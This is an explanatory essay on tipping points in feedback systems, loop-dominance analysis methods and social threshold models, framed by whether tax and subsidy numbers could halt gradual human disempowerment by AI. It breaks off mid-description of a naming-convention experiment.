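# Tipping points in feedback systems, and whether taxes, subsidies or transfers could halt human disempowerment by AI

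## What has to be true for a small change in a number to flip a system?

A tipping point is a level of some quantity beyond which a system's own feedback carries it into a different lasting state. Sociologists coined the term to describe how white residents left American neighbourhoods in the mid-twentieth century once the share of black residents had passed a certain level. Ecologists, climate scientists and economists later adopted it. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven cases from magnets to energy systems, found that its meaning loosened as it spread. A parallel line of work, system dynamics, models companies, cities and whole economies as webs of feedback loops. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

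Some researchers fear that AI could cause gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as these come to need them less. Governments already have tools that affect this process, including taxes on capital, subsidies for employment and transfers to households, each set by a number in a law. A small change in one of these numbers usually has little or no noticeable effect, but occasionally it shifts the whole system into a different state. The outcome depends on how the feedback works, as a model with a single variable can show.

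### Stocks, flows and loops

Let x be the share of people in a town who have adopted some practice, such as cycling to work. System dynamicists call a quantity like x a stock because it accumulates, like water in a bathtub. Flows raise or lower a stock. Here the inflow is people taking up cycling and the outflow is people giving it up. A parameter is a number that the system's own feedback does not change in the short run, such as a tax rate or how easily cyclists persuade their neighbours.

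Feedback occurs when the stock affects its own flows. A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes that amplifies a change in the quantity where it starts. For example, the more people have flu, the more people they infect. A balancing loop counteracts the change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. A loop's gain is how strongly a change in a quantity feeds back to that quantity through the loop. Most systems contain several loops, and a loop or set of loops is dominant when it accounts for most of the system's current behaviour.

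A resting state is a level at which inflow and outflow cancel, so the stock stays constant. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push and unstable if the push grows. A teaching example in *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) shows how fragile a balance of flows can be. In a population model with only births and deaths, the population stays constant when students set the average lifetime to exactly 10, because the two opposing loops happen to match. If the lifetime is any shorter, the population declines. Once the model has a capacity limit, the population settles without such an exact setting, because the capacity loop is inactive at first and strengthens as the population rises, until growth stops.

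### When one contact is enough

Suppose that a single cyclist can persuade a neighbour. The share of cyclists then changes at the speed

dx/dt = b·x·(1 − x) − 0.20·x

The equation and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. The parameter b is the rate at which a cyclist would convert others if everyone else were a non-cyclist. The factor (1 − x) lowers that rate as the share of non-cyclists falls. The last term is the outflow of cyclists, who give up at a rate of 0.20 a year.

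When cyclists are rare, each one wins about b converts a year and drops out at a rate of 0.20. If b is 0.19, the balancing loop of people giving up is slightly stronger than the reinforcing loop of persuasion, and cycling dies out. If b is 0.21, the reinforcing loop is slightly stronger, and cycling spreads. A change of 0.02 is enough to change which loop is stronger because it takes b past 0.20. That is a critical value in the strict sense, meaning a level of a parameter at which resting states appear, vanish or change stability. Zero cycling is a stable resting state when b is below 0.20 and an unstable one when b is above it.

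The effect is still small. Cycling's new resting share is 1 − 0.20/b, or 4.8% at b = 0.21. Growth is also slow, starting at about 1% a year, so the share takes nearly 300 years to climb from 1% to 4%. The change is fully reversible, since cycling dwindles to nothing again if b returns to 0.19.

This is because persuasion is strongest at the start. Each cyclist wins b·(1 − x) converts a year, which falls as x rises. The reinforcing loop starts with a margin of only 0.01 over the dropout rate, and that margin is gone once one person in twenty cycles, because fewer non-cyclists are left to convert. Epidemiologists know the same threshold as a reproduction number of 1, the point at which each infected person infects one other. Krueger and colleagues call a threshold "safe" if the system moves smoothly onto a nearby new state, and "dangerous" if no nearby state remains.

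### When it takes two

Many practices do not spread on a single exposure. People may want to see two friends do something before they try it themselves, a pattern that sociologists call complex contagion. If contacts are random, the chance that two given contacts are both adopters is x², which suggests a different equation, again purely illustrative:

dx/dt = 0.05 + b·x²·(1 − x) − x

The 0.05 is the rate at which people take up the practice for reasons of their own. For simplicity, it stays constant even as non-adopters run out. One unit of time is now the average time an adopter keeps the practice, so the dropout rate is 1. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the resting shares.

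| b | Low resting share (stable) | Middle resting share (unstable) | High resting share (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.3% | none | none |
| 4.5 | 7.1% | 22% | 71% |
| 5.5 | 9.4% | 12.3% | 78% |
| 5.6 | none | none | 79% |

A town with b at 5.5 can rest at a share of 9.4%. If b rises to 5.6, an increase of less than 2%, the low resting state no longer exists and the share climbs to about 79%.

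Unlike in the one-contact model, persuasion now gets stronger as more people adopt. Each adopter brings in b·x·(1 − x) others per spell, which at b = 5.6 is about 0.5 when 10% of people have adopted and 1.4 when half have. The dropout loop dominates at low shares and persuasion dominates in the middle range. Near the top, growth stops because few people are left to persuade. The system therefore has two stable resting states with an unstable one between them. As b rises, the low state and the unstable state move towards each other, and at b ≈ 5.58 they merge and disappear. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes this merger, which mathematicians call a saddle-node or fold bifurcation, as the most studied route to tipping.

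The flip can start slowly. Just past the critical value, inflow barely exceeds outflow, so at b = 5.6 the share takes roughly 75 average spells to rise from 9.4% to 15%, then about seven more to reach 70%. Anyone who raised b and looked at the data after twenty spells would conclude that the policy had failed. The slow start can also help, because fairly quick action can still rescue a system that has crossed its threshold but has not yet moved far, as Hastings and colleagues point out with coral reefs in mind.

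With the town now at 79%, putting b back to 5.5 lowers the share by less than a percentage point, and at 4.5 the share is still 71%. The high resting state vanishes only when b falls below about 3.59, and the share then drops from about 47% to about 6%. A step of 0.1 caused the change, but reversing it takes a cut of about 2.0. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes a larger reversal of the parameter than the step that caused it. A subsidy that tips a system can therefore shrink a good deal later without losing what it achieved. But if a government lets the system tip the wrong way, restoring the old tax rate won't reverse the change.

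The squared term produces a jump only if the group effect is strong enough. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018) worked out how strong in *Simplicial models of social contagion*. In their model a person can pick up a behaviour from one contact, or from two contacts together in a group of three. Call the strength of the one-to-one channel λ and that of the group channel λ_Δ, each relative to the rate at which people drop the behaviour. If λ_Δ is 1 or less, adoption starts smoothly at λ = 1, as in the one-contact model. If λ_Δ exceeds 1, adoption starts with a jump, and once widespread it can sustain itself down to λ = 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ, which is below 1. For λ_Δ = 2.5 that lower limit is about 0.66. Between 0.66 and 1, no adoption and widespread adoption are both stable, and the starting share of adopters determines which one results. At λ = 0.75, for instance, adoption by their formula dies out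 if it starts below 20% and settles at 50% if it starts above.

Iacopini and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 2,000 agents. In the range where both outcomes are stable, a behaviour that started with 1% of the agents died out and one that started with 40% persisted. The pattern also appeared in simulations on networks built from recorded face-to-face contacts in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on realistic social networks, but no evidence that any particular practice spreads this way.

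A small change in a parameter can flip a system only under fairly demanding conditions. The system needs a reinforcing loop whose gain rises, at least over some range, with the quantity the loop increases. In that range the loop must be stronger than the balancing loops, and some further limit must then stop the change at a new resting state far from the old one. The parameter must also already be close to its critical value. In the two-contact model, raising b by 0.1 flips the town at 5.5, but raising it from 4.5 to 4.6 moves the low resting share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

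### Events that are easy to confuse

People use "tipping" for at least three different things, and mixing them up leads to bad inferences about policy.

The dominant feedback loop can change during ordinary growth. In the one-contact model, with b at 0.40 and a starting share of 1%, adoption accelerates until the share reaches 25%, then slows and settles at 50%. The reinforcing loop dominates during the acceleration and the balancing loops dominate afterwards, although b stays constant and no resting state appears or vanishes. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) reports the same shift in a standard model of growth towards a limit, and *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) finds one in the Bass model, which marketing researchers use for the spread of new products. Every S-shaped growth curve of this kind contains such a shift.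 Formal measures of dominance can identify when it happens, but the shift is not evidence of whether a tax could flip the system.

For taxes and subsidies, the event that matters is a parameter passing a critical value. This changes which resting states exist, and the system moves because the one it was in has disappeared.

A system can also flip while every parameter stays fixed, if something pushes the stock past a critical mass, the share of people or firms beyond which a change spreads by itself. In the two-contact model at b = 5.5, the critical mass is the unstable resting share, 12.3%. If a campaign lifts adoption from 9.4% to 12% and then ends, the share slides back, but if it reaches 13%, the share continues to 78% without the campaign. Experimenters have looked for similar thresholds in the spread of conventions through groups of people. Lakes can also flip this way. A shallow lake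 can be clear and full of plants or turbid and full of algae, and *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) reports that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often switch a turbid lake to a stable clear state, so managers do not have to keep the fish out permanently.

In *Tipping Points*, Lamberson and Page (2012) distinguish direct tips from contextual tips. In a direct tip, a gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, as when adoption passes its critical mass. In a contextual tip, a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another, as when b passes its critical value and adoption jumps. Their more useful claim is that contextual change often makes direct tips possible. Their example is a state where worsening human rights create the potential for an uprising.

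In the table above, a campaign would have to win over another 15% of the population to reach critical mass at b = 4.5, but only another 3% at b = 5.5. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) describes the same sequence in ecology, where an ecosystem usually loses resilience first and a different event then triggers the switch. A subsidy too small to flip a market can therefore still matter by bringing the threshold within reach of a campaign or a lucky shock, so an evaluation that credits the final shock with the whole effect will be wrong.

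Hastings and colleagues add other ways a system can flip. Random fluctuations or one large disturbance can carry it across the boundary. A parameter can also change too fast for the system to keep up, so that it ends in a different state even though the same change made slowly would not have flipped it.

Krueger and colleagues contrast a definition of a tipping point by Lenton and co-authors, which allows gradual change, with one by Abrams and co-authors, which requires feedback, a threshold and persistence. If a tipping point is any critical value or critical mass beyond which reinforcing feedback carries the system to a different resting state, then even the one-contact model has one, at b = 0.20, though crossing it takes the system only to 4.8%. That is a reason to ask, for any claimed tipping point, how far away the new state is and what it would take to return.

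The real system may also not have two states. Lakes are the textbook case, but even there Krueger and colleagues cite studies in which algae rise in proportion to nutrients over several years, with no second state. There is more reason for doubt in social systems, because nobody can hold everything else constant while raising and lowering one number.

### Where numbers rank

The best-known statement on what to expect from changing numbers comes from Donella Meadows, a biophysicist who trained under Forrester. She first wrote her list of nine places to intervene in a system on a flip chart, during a meeting about the new global trade regime, and *Whole Earth* published it in 1997. The list ranked "Numbers (subsidies, taxes, standards)" last.

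Meadows later extended the list to twelve places and again ranked numbers as the weakest. The version in the journal Solutions gives this order, from weakest to strongest: numbers; the size of buffers (stocks large enough to steady a system); the physical layout of stocks and flows; the length of delays; the strength of balancing loops; the gain of reinforcing loops; who has access to what information; rules; the power of a system to change its own structure; the system's goals; the shared beliefs from which those goals arise; and the ability to stand outside any such set of beliefs.

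She uses examples to argue that changing numbers has little power, though she guesses that they get about 95% of the attention. Caps on campaign contributions have not cleaned up politics, and decades of central banks adjusting interest rates have not ended business cycles. She also writes that after decades of very strict standards, the air in Los Angeles is less dirty but not clean. This example slightly weakens her case, because less dirty air is worth having even if the system behaves as before. Her claim is about changing how a system behaves, so it is compatible with changes in numbers having substantial, proportionate effects.

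She also made an exception for numbers that enter a range that sets off something higher on the list. Her standard examples are interest rates and birth rates, which control the gain of reinforcing loops. This happens at b = 5.58 in the two-contact model, where a change in b makes the persuasion loop dominant. In 1997 she thought that the most common critical number was the length of a delay in a feedback loop. The longer list includes delays as a separate item, so taxes and subsidies have an even weaker claim to the exception.

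Meadows wrote that critical numbers are "not nearly as common as people seem to think they are", because evolution or design keeps most systems well away from their sensitive ranges. She gave no count. This was her considered judgement after building many such models, and she called the order of her own list "slithery", with exceptions to every item. Given her reason, the judgement is probably weakest for systems that are new or that a new technology is changing fast, since they have had little time to settle at a safe distance from their critical values.

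Meadows ranks taxes and subsidies last on her list, but some taxes can act at points she ranks higher. She names progressive income tax and inheritance tax as ways to weaken a reinforcing loop she calls "success to the successful", in which winners get the means to win again. Reducing the gain of such a loop ranks five places above taxes and subsidies. She ranks higher still a water price that rises steeply once pumping exceeds the rate at which an aquifer refills, because it gives users feedback they did not have before.

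In the two-contact model, the practice spreads to 79% of people when b is fixed at 5.6. Suppose a rule instead makes b start at 5.6 and fall in proportion to the share of people who have not yet adopted. The high resting state then disappears, though only narrowly at these values, and adoption settles at about 8%.

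## How can one tell which feedback loop is in control?

The cycling town has one stock and three loops, so one can compare the loops by hand in a minute. Larger models can have hundreds of stocks and millions of loops, and it is easy to misjudge which loops are in control. System dynamicists have worked for more than forty years on calculations that identify the loops behind a model's behaviour at a given moment. These calculations use only the model's equations, so they can't reveal a loop that the modeller left out.

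### The sign of a slope

Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defined "shifts in loop dominance", a term that had been used loosely. A loop through a single stock x is reinforcing if the stock's rate of change rises as x rises, and balancing if it falls. When several loops pass through the stock, the dominant polarity is the sign of the slope of the stock's net rate of change against x, and dominance shifts where that sign changes. In the one-contact cycling model with b at 0.40, the slope is 0.40·(1 − 2x) − 0.20, which changes sign at the 25% share where growth starts to slow.

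The sign does not show how strong each loop is. In *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, Hayward and Roach recall that whenever Hayward attributed a slowdown to a particular loop, one of his system dynamics students asked him to prove it. He sent them to a test that David Ford published in 1999, which deletes a loop and runs the model again. In a model of a disease without recovery, infections slow down from the start if the reinforcing loop is deleted. If the balancing loop is deleted, they speed up until nobody is left to infect. Some students then asked how much each loop accelerates a stock, which Ford's test does not measure.

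One can tell from the slope, because it splits into one term per loop. *Model Behavior and the Strengths of Causal Loops* (Hayward, 2012) works this out for a model of the same form as the cycling one. The terms, called loop gains, are b·(1 − x) for persuasion, −b·x for the shrinking pool of non-cyclists, and −0.20 for dropping out.

| Share of cyclists | Persuasion | Shrinking pool | Dropping out | Sum |
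|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.396 | −0.004 | −0.20 | +0.192 |
| 25% | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.24 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Two methods extend this to larger models. The pathway participation metric grew out of Mohammad Mojtahedzadeh's work in the 1990s, including *Confusion in the Polarity of Major Loops* (Mojtahedzadeh and Richardson, 1995), which broke a large loop into pathways. The metric follows one stock and divides its history into phases in which the stock keeps curving the same way. It then expresses each pathway's influence on the curve as a percentage, and the pathway with the largest influence in the direction of the observed curve counts as dominant. Hayward and Boswell, in *Model behaviour and the concept of loop impact*, kept the raw numbers, which they call loop impacts. When no single loop outweighs all the loops pulling the other way, their method treats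 the smallest set that does as dominant together.

Both methods are clear for a single stock but awkward for more than one. If a loop runs through stocks x and y, the impact of y on x is the gain of that link multiplied by the ratio of the two stocks' speeds, (dy/dt)/(dx/dt). The ratio becomes infinite whenever x stops changing at a peak or trough. The loop also has two impacts, one for each stock, and dominance can look different depending on which stock one follows. Hayward (2020), in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure*, averaged them, but the average doesn't correspond to any one stock's curve. Christian Kampmann and Rogelio Oliva pointed out that when a system oscillates, the sign of the pathway metric keeps changing during a cycle even if the loops' relative contributions stay constant.

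Hayward's 2012 paper also shows that a fixed charge, such as a tax of a set amount, can reverse the outcome without changing which loop dominates. Suppose a stock grows by 10% a year through a reinforcing loop and loses a fixed amount e each year. The reinforcing loop dominates whatever e is, because a fixed loss is not part of any loop. But the stock grows only if it starts above e/0.10. A stock that starts at 15 grows if e is 1 and shrinks to nothing if e is 2.

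### Growth rates and elasticities

Eigenvalue elasticity analysis starts from the behaviour of the whole system. Over a short enough period, a linear model approximates most models well, and its behaviour is a sum of simple patterns that grow, decay or oscillate. Each pattern has a rate, called an eigenvalue, which is positive for growth and negative for decay. Oscillations have pairs of complex eigenvalues. An eigenvalue's elasticity with respect to a loop is the percentage by which the eigenvalue changes when the loop's gain changes by 1%.

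Nathan Forrester was the first to show that these elasticities can explain what each loop contributes in a linear model, according to *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*. He did so in a 1982 MIT doctoral thesis on economic stabilisation policy. Later researchers extended the idea to nonlinear models by recalculating the eigenvalues during the simulation. In the disease model without recovery, for example, Hayward and Roach found that the eigenvalue falls from 0.5 through zero to −0.5. The reinforcing loop has more influence on the eigenvalue until it reaches zero, after which the balancing loop has more.

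The method's great strength is that it still works when a system is at or near rest, provided the system is close to linear. It requires a good deal of linear algebra, and the existing software needs smooth equations. When Oliva analysed his own model of service quality, he had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed the simulation results. The elasticities describe patterns of behaviour, so connecting them to a specific stock takes a further calculation. In *On structural dominance analysis*, Oliva (2020) answers the main criticisms and argues that formal links between structure and behaviour will matter more as models grow and standards of evidence rise.

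### Loops That Matter

William Schoenberg, Pål Davidsen and Robert Eberlein wanted a method that uses only the numbers from an ordinary simulation run. Theirs, Loops That Matter, begins with single links. If z depends on x and other variables, the link score of x on z is

score(x → z) = |Δₓz / Δz| × sign(Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δx and Δz are the changes in x and z over one time step, and Δₓz is the change z would have made if only x had changed. The first factor gives the size of the contribution and the second its direction. If either x or z did not change, the score is zero.

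A link score measures how much a variable contributed to the change in another over the last step, which can differ a lot from the effect that changing it would have. If z = 2x + y, and x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5, then z rises from 14 to 19. With y still at 4, z would have reached 18, so x accounts for 4 of the 5 units and has a score of 4/5, while y has a score of 1/5. If y had risen by 6 instead, z would have risen by 10 and the scores would have been 4/10 for x and 6/10 for y, although z would still be twice as sensitive to x as to y.

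Scores can exceed 1 when influences oppose each other. In a second example from the paper, z = (w + x)/y falls from 3 to 2.8 while all three inputs rise. The scores are 5 for w, 3.33 for x and −6 for y.

The link from a flow to a stock needs its own rule, because even a constant inflow adds to the stock. The original rule divided each flow by the net flow, so for inflow i and outflow o, the inflow scored |i/(i − o)| and the outflow scored −|o/(i − o)|.

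The loop score is the product of the link scores around the loop. It is positive for a reinforcing loop, negative for a balancing loop, and zero if any link in the loop is inactive. The relative loop score is the loop score divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all the loops, and lies between −1 and 1. A loop or set of loops is dominant if it accounts for at least 50% of the change in behaviour across all stocks over the chosen period. The comparison covers only stocks that feedback connects to one another, so a model with unconnected parts has a separate result for each part.

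Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein tried the method on the Bass model of how a new product spreads. Their market has one million people, one of whom has already adopted the product. Each person has 100 contacts a year, and 1.5% of contacts between an adopter and a non-adopter lead to an adoption. The reinforcing loop is word of mouth, and the balancing loop is the shrinking pool of non-adopters.

| Time (years) | Reinforcing loop: score | Relative score | Balancing loop: score | Relative score |
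|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9.5 | 11.46 | 0.535 | −9.958 | −0.465 |
| 9.5625 | 9,806 | 0.512 | −9,358 | −0.488 |
| 9.625 | 10.41 | 0.488 | −10.91 | −0.512 |
| 15 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Dominance passes to the balancing loop between times 9.5625 and 9.625, when about half the market has adopted. Raw scores run into the thousands there because adoptions per year are at their peak and hardly change from one step to the next, which puts a number close to zero in the denominator. The relative scores remain readable. (Solving the equation exactly puts the crossing at about 9.2 years. The simulation's time steps of a sixteenth of a year make it slightly late.)

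The contact rate stays at 100 and the adoption fraction at 0.015 throughout. The market is heading for full adoption both before and after the shift, so this is ordinary growth and not a tipping point.

Several methods give similar results on small models. In a model of yeast cells that multiply, produce alcohol and die of it, Loops That Matter and the pathway metric agree on the sequence of four dominant loops, and the other methods differ mainly on the third phase. The agreement weakens with an epidemic model that includes recovery. Hayward and Roach found that loop impact and Loops That Matter place the shifts at different times, and eigenvalue analysis gives recovery a larger role in the second half of the epidemic. They do not consider any of the methods wrong, since each measures something different. Their comparison, which includes an "energy" method of their own that adds up a loop's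 effect over a period, comes down to this:

| Method | What it reports for a loop | Numbers per loop | Covers outside influences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway participation | Share of a stock's curvature | One per stock | Yes |
| Loop impact | Curvature added to a stock | One per stock | Yes |
| Loops That Matter | Share of change in the whole system | One | No |
| Eigenvalue elasticity | Sensitivity of each behaviour pattern to the loop's gain | One per pattern | No |
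| Energy | Cumulative effect on stocks over a period | One, or one per stock | Yes |

A date for a shift in dominance therefore means little unless the analyst also names the method used to find it. The fourth column matters for economic questions because when outside forces, such as imported technology, cause most of a model's behavior, its dominant loop may explain very little.

### The 2023 correction

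Under the original rule for flows, the scores depended on how the modeller had drawn the flows. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, 2023) corrected this defect. In an example from an earlier conference version of the paper, a stock's inflow rises from 5 to 10 and its outflow from 4 to 5. The old rule gives scores of 10/5 for the inflow and 5/5 for the outflow. If the modeller instead merges the two into one net flow, which is mathematically the same model, the scores become 5/4 and 1/4.

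The corrected rule divides the change in each flow by the change in the net flow. Here the inflow changed by 5, the outflow by 1 and the net flow by 4, so the scores are 5/4 and 1/4 however the modeller draws the diagram. In a model with one stock, the corrected relative scores equal the pathway participation percentages.

In the cycling model, growth has been slowing for some time when the share reaches 40%, yet the old rule still gives persuasion a relative score of 51% there and keeps it above 50% all the way to the resting share. The corrected rule gives persuasion 40%, the same as its share of the gains in the first table above (0.24 out of 0.60), and correctly puts the shift at 25%. The correction doesn't change the scores in the Bass run, because each stock there has only one flow and a single flow scores 1 under either rule. The commercial modelling package Stella has included the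 method since 2020, when Schoenberg's doctoral thesis, *Loops that Matter*, appeared. Analyses that used the original rule are worth rechecking wherever a stock has several flows.

### Why the scores do not name the number

A tax rate in a model is usually held constant during a run, so its link scores are zero by definition. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein acknowledge this but note that constants still matter because they affect how other variables change. They study constants by changing them and rerunning the model. In a model of a factory that hires and fires workers to keep its inventory on target, they set the time it takes to hire or fire to 1, 6 and 11. The loop through inventory dominated in all three runs, but longer hiring times made the oscillations stronger and longer-lasting.

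Schoenberg and colleagues give an example in which a number does pass a critical value. Two stocks influence each other through a loop that makes them oscillate. One stock also has a balancing loop that damps the oscillation, and the other has a reinforcing loop, with gain d, that amplifies the oscillation.

| d | Average share of damping loop | Average share of reinforcing loop | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
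| 0.06 | 32% | 24% | Dies away |
| 0.10 | 28% | 28% | Continues unchanged |
| 0.14 | 26% | 32% | Grows |

The critical value of d is 0.10, where the two shares are equal. The loop scores alone did not identify d, and the pattern became visible only after three runs. The eigenvalues give the critical value in one step, because the oscillation's growth rate is (d − 0.10)/2, which changes sign at 0.10.

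The loop that connects the two stocks accounts for the remaining share, 42% to 44% in every run. It is the strongest of the three loops throughout, but changing its gain would affect how fast the system oscillates, not whether the oscillation grows or dies out. It would therefore be the wrong place to start an intervention.

The scores are also zero when nothing in the model is changing. In the two-contact model from the previous section, the town rests at 9.4% when b is 5.5, just below the critical value of about 5.58. Every loop score is zero at that point, even though a government would want to know then how close the town is to flipping.

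The gains do contain this information. Their sum at the low resting state is −0.60 when b is 3.5, −0.43 when b is 4.5 and −0.11 when b is 5.5, and it reaches zero at the critical value of b. A 1% increase in the gain of persuasion brings the sum about 0.7% closer to zero at b = 3.5 and 8% closer at b = 5.5. An elasticity analysis would therefore correctly identify b as the number to worry about.

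Relying on the elasticity would also understate the danger. If b rises by 1%, from 5.5 to 5.555, the sum goes from −0.11 to −0.056, about half the remaining distance to zero. The elasticity assumes that the share of adopters stays at 9.4%, but the share rises to 10%, where persuasion is stronger. Elasticities are useful for deciding which numbers to test, but finding the critical value still requires changing the number and running the model again.

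### Overwhelmed by interruptions

System dynamics has a well-known model in which a feedback loop takes over and the system collapses. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) uses existing case studies of disasters to build a formal model of how organisations respond to a steady stream of individually familiar interruptions. In the model, the quantity of interruptions matters, not their novelty. At first the organisation offsets a growing backlog. If too much accumulates, it passes from a "resilient, self-regulating regime" to a "fragile, self-escalating regime" in which the backlog feeds its own growth. In the terms used here, a balancing loop dominates at first, and then a reinforcing loop takes over.

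A sketch with one stock, much simpler than their model and with invented numbers, shows where the threshold comes from. Let x be the number of unresolved problems in a hospital emergency department and a the number of new ones per hour. Suppose the staff resolve x·(1 − x/40) problems an hour, so that

dx/dt = a − x·(1 − x/40)

A backlog of x open problems affects its own size through two loops. When it grows, staff work harder, and this balancing loop has a gain of −(1 − x/40). But a longer backlog also strains staff and makes them switch between tasks more often, which slows the work on each problem. This reinforcing loop has a gain of x/40. Staff resolve the most problems, 10 an hour, when 20 are open, and they resolve none when 40 are open.

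| New problems per hour (a) | Resting backlog (stable) | Critical mass (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 9.6 | 16 | 24 |
| 10.1 | none | none |

With 7.5 new problems an hour, the department normally has 10 open. If a bus crash adds 18 at once, the backlog reaches 28 and then shrinks back to 10. If the crash adds 22, the backlog reaches 32 and keeps growing, even though arrivals have returned to normal. At 9.6 an hour the department still copes, but any surge of more than 8 would overwhelm it. Above 10 an hour the backlog grows even without a surge, because there is no level at which it holds steady.

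Recovering is much harder. With 36 problems open, the staff resolve only 3.6 an hour, so the backlog won't shrink unless arrivals fall below that rate. A few hours earlier, the same staff could keep up with 9.6 arrivals an hour. Unlike the town of cyclists, the department has no second resting state, and the backlog grows until arrivals stop or someone sends help.

The reinforcing loop becomes the stronger one at a backlog of 20, but at 7.5 arrivals an hour the critical mass is 30. Between 20 and 30, the backlog still shrinks, and the reinforcing loop speeds up the recovery because each resolved problem makes the next one easier. So even in a system with a tipping point, the shift in dominance and the point of no return can be far apart. An alarm set to a relative loop score of 50% would go off too early here.

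Rudolph and Repenning derived their theory from cases of disaster, so those cases aren't an independent test of it. Their model is a good argument that ordinary events can cause a collapse if there are enough of them, but finding out how many interruptions a particular organisation can take would require measurements from that organisation.

### Using the tools to find leverage points

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein proposed two ways in 2020 to have software do the repeated runs. An optimiser could search for parameter values that strengthen helpful loops and weaken harmful ones. Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly varied numbers, could show how easily dominance changes when a policy changes. Either would make up for part of what the scores leave out, and Monte Carlo analysis might also reveal an unsuspected critical value if the random values fell on both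 sides of it.

The maker of Stella, isee systems, runs a webinar called *Loop Dominance Analysis and Leverage Point Identification with Loops That Matter*, which teaches modellers how to use the scores to find places to intervene. Schoenberg and Eberlein were both affiliated with the company when they published the method, so tests by outsiders would be particularly valuable.

Independent checks have begun with the older loop impact method. *An Open-Source Python Replication of the Loop Impact Method* reports a free version of Hayward and Boswell's algorithm, which its developers want to extend to models built in other packages. On a simple growth model, it matched the published times of the shifts in control to within 2%. The developers traced the remaining discrepancies, in the yeast model and a model of market growth, to tables of numbers missing from the original publication. The replication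 successfully checked the arithmetic where the data were available, but it leaves open whether the loops that the method picks out are good places to intervene.

Hayward and Roach list that question as future work, both for understanding behaviour and for predicting the effect of interventions. They also know of no research on how much a system's behaviour depends on the formulas modellers choose for a given set of stocks and loops. The choice can matter a great deal. For example, the one-contact and two-contact models have the same loops, but adoption jumps only in the second.

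## Do groups of people have a critical mass?

In the two cycling models, everyone responded to their neighbours in the same assumed way. In reality, some people start things, some follow early and some hold out to the end. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that these differences determine whether a group tips. Experimenters have since tested the idea on paid volunteers and, more recently, on AI systems.

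### A riot of one hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins in. Thresholds differ between people. For example, a crowd of 100 people in a square might have one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

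If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so no one joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe a violent mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

The second crowd is only one rioter short of its critical mass of two. If a passer-by joined the window-breaker, the two people with a threshold of 2 would join as well, and everyone else would follow.

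The strength of the reinforcing loop depends on how many people's thresholds each new participant crosses. In the first crowd, that number is one at every step. In larger populations it depends on how many people have thresholds just above the current level of participation, so a poll that reports only the average threshold can be a poor guide to how many people will take part. Suppose, for illustration, that thresholds in a big city follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the population. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12 percentage points, participation settles at about 4%. If it is 12.5 points, the low resting state no longer exists and nearly everyone ends up taking part. The average resident is equally reluctant in both cases, but the wider spread means there are slightly more eager people to start things off.

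Variety within a group can also prevent a jump. Krueger and colleagues point out that Granovetter's model has the same structure as a model of a bundle of fibres under load, where each fibre that snaps shifts its load to the others. The first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail if the fibres are equally strong, but damage builds up gradually if their strengths vary widely.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem in where people choose to live. In checkerboard models, which James Sakoda developed first and Schelling later, members of two groups move when their surroundings don't suit them. Unlike someone joining a riot, who adds one to a single count, someone who moves house changes the mix in both the street they leave and the one they enter. Segregation can therefore emerge even if nobody wants it. Krueger and colleagues report that a preference not to be in the minority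 is enough.

Schelling also noted that when a neighbourhood tips depends on the whole spread of tolerances, not just the average or most common level, as well as on the starting mix and the rules by which people move. Data from American cities support this. Early studies concluded that there was no universal or predictable tipping point. Later ones found tipping points that differed between cities and shifted as racial attitudes changed. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping came to depend less on those attitudes and more on whether residents had somewhere else to live. Critics say Schelling's account leaves out differences in wealth and power and the racist policies that kept neighbourhoods apart, so a good fit to his model would not show that preferences were the main cause.

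### Naming a face

Researchers can't set the size of a minority in a neighbourhood and watch what happens, but they can in an online game. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes such a game, played by 194 people divided at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed them a photograph of a face, the same one throughout. Both players typed a name for it. If the names matched, each player earned $0.10. If not, each lost $0.10, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed. They did not know how large the group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

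Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, whom the other players could not tell from ordinary participants, then all began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. Centola and colleagues ran five trials, each with two groups of the same size. The committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other.

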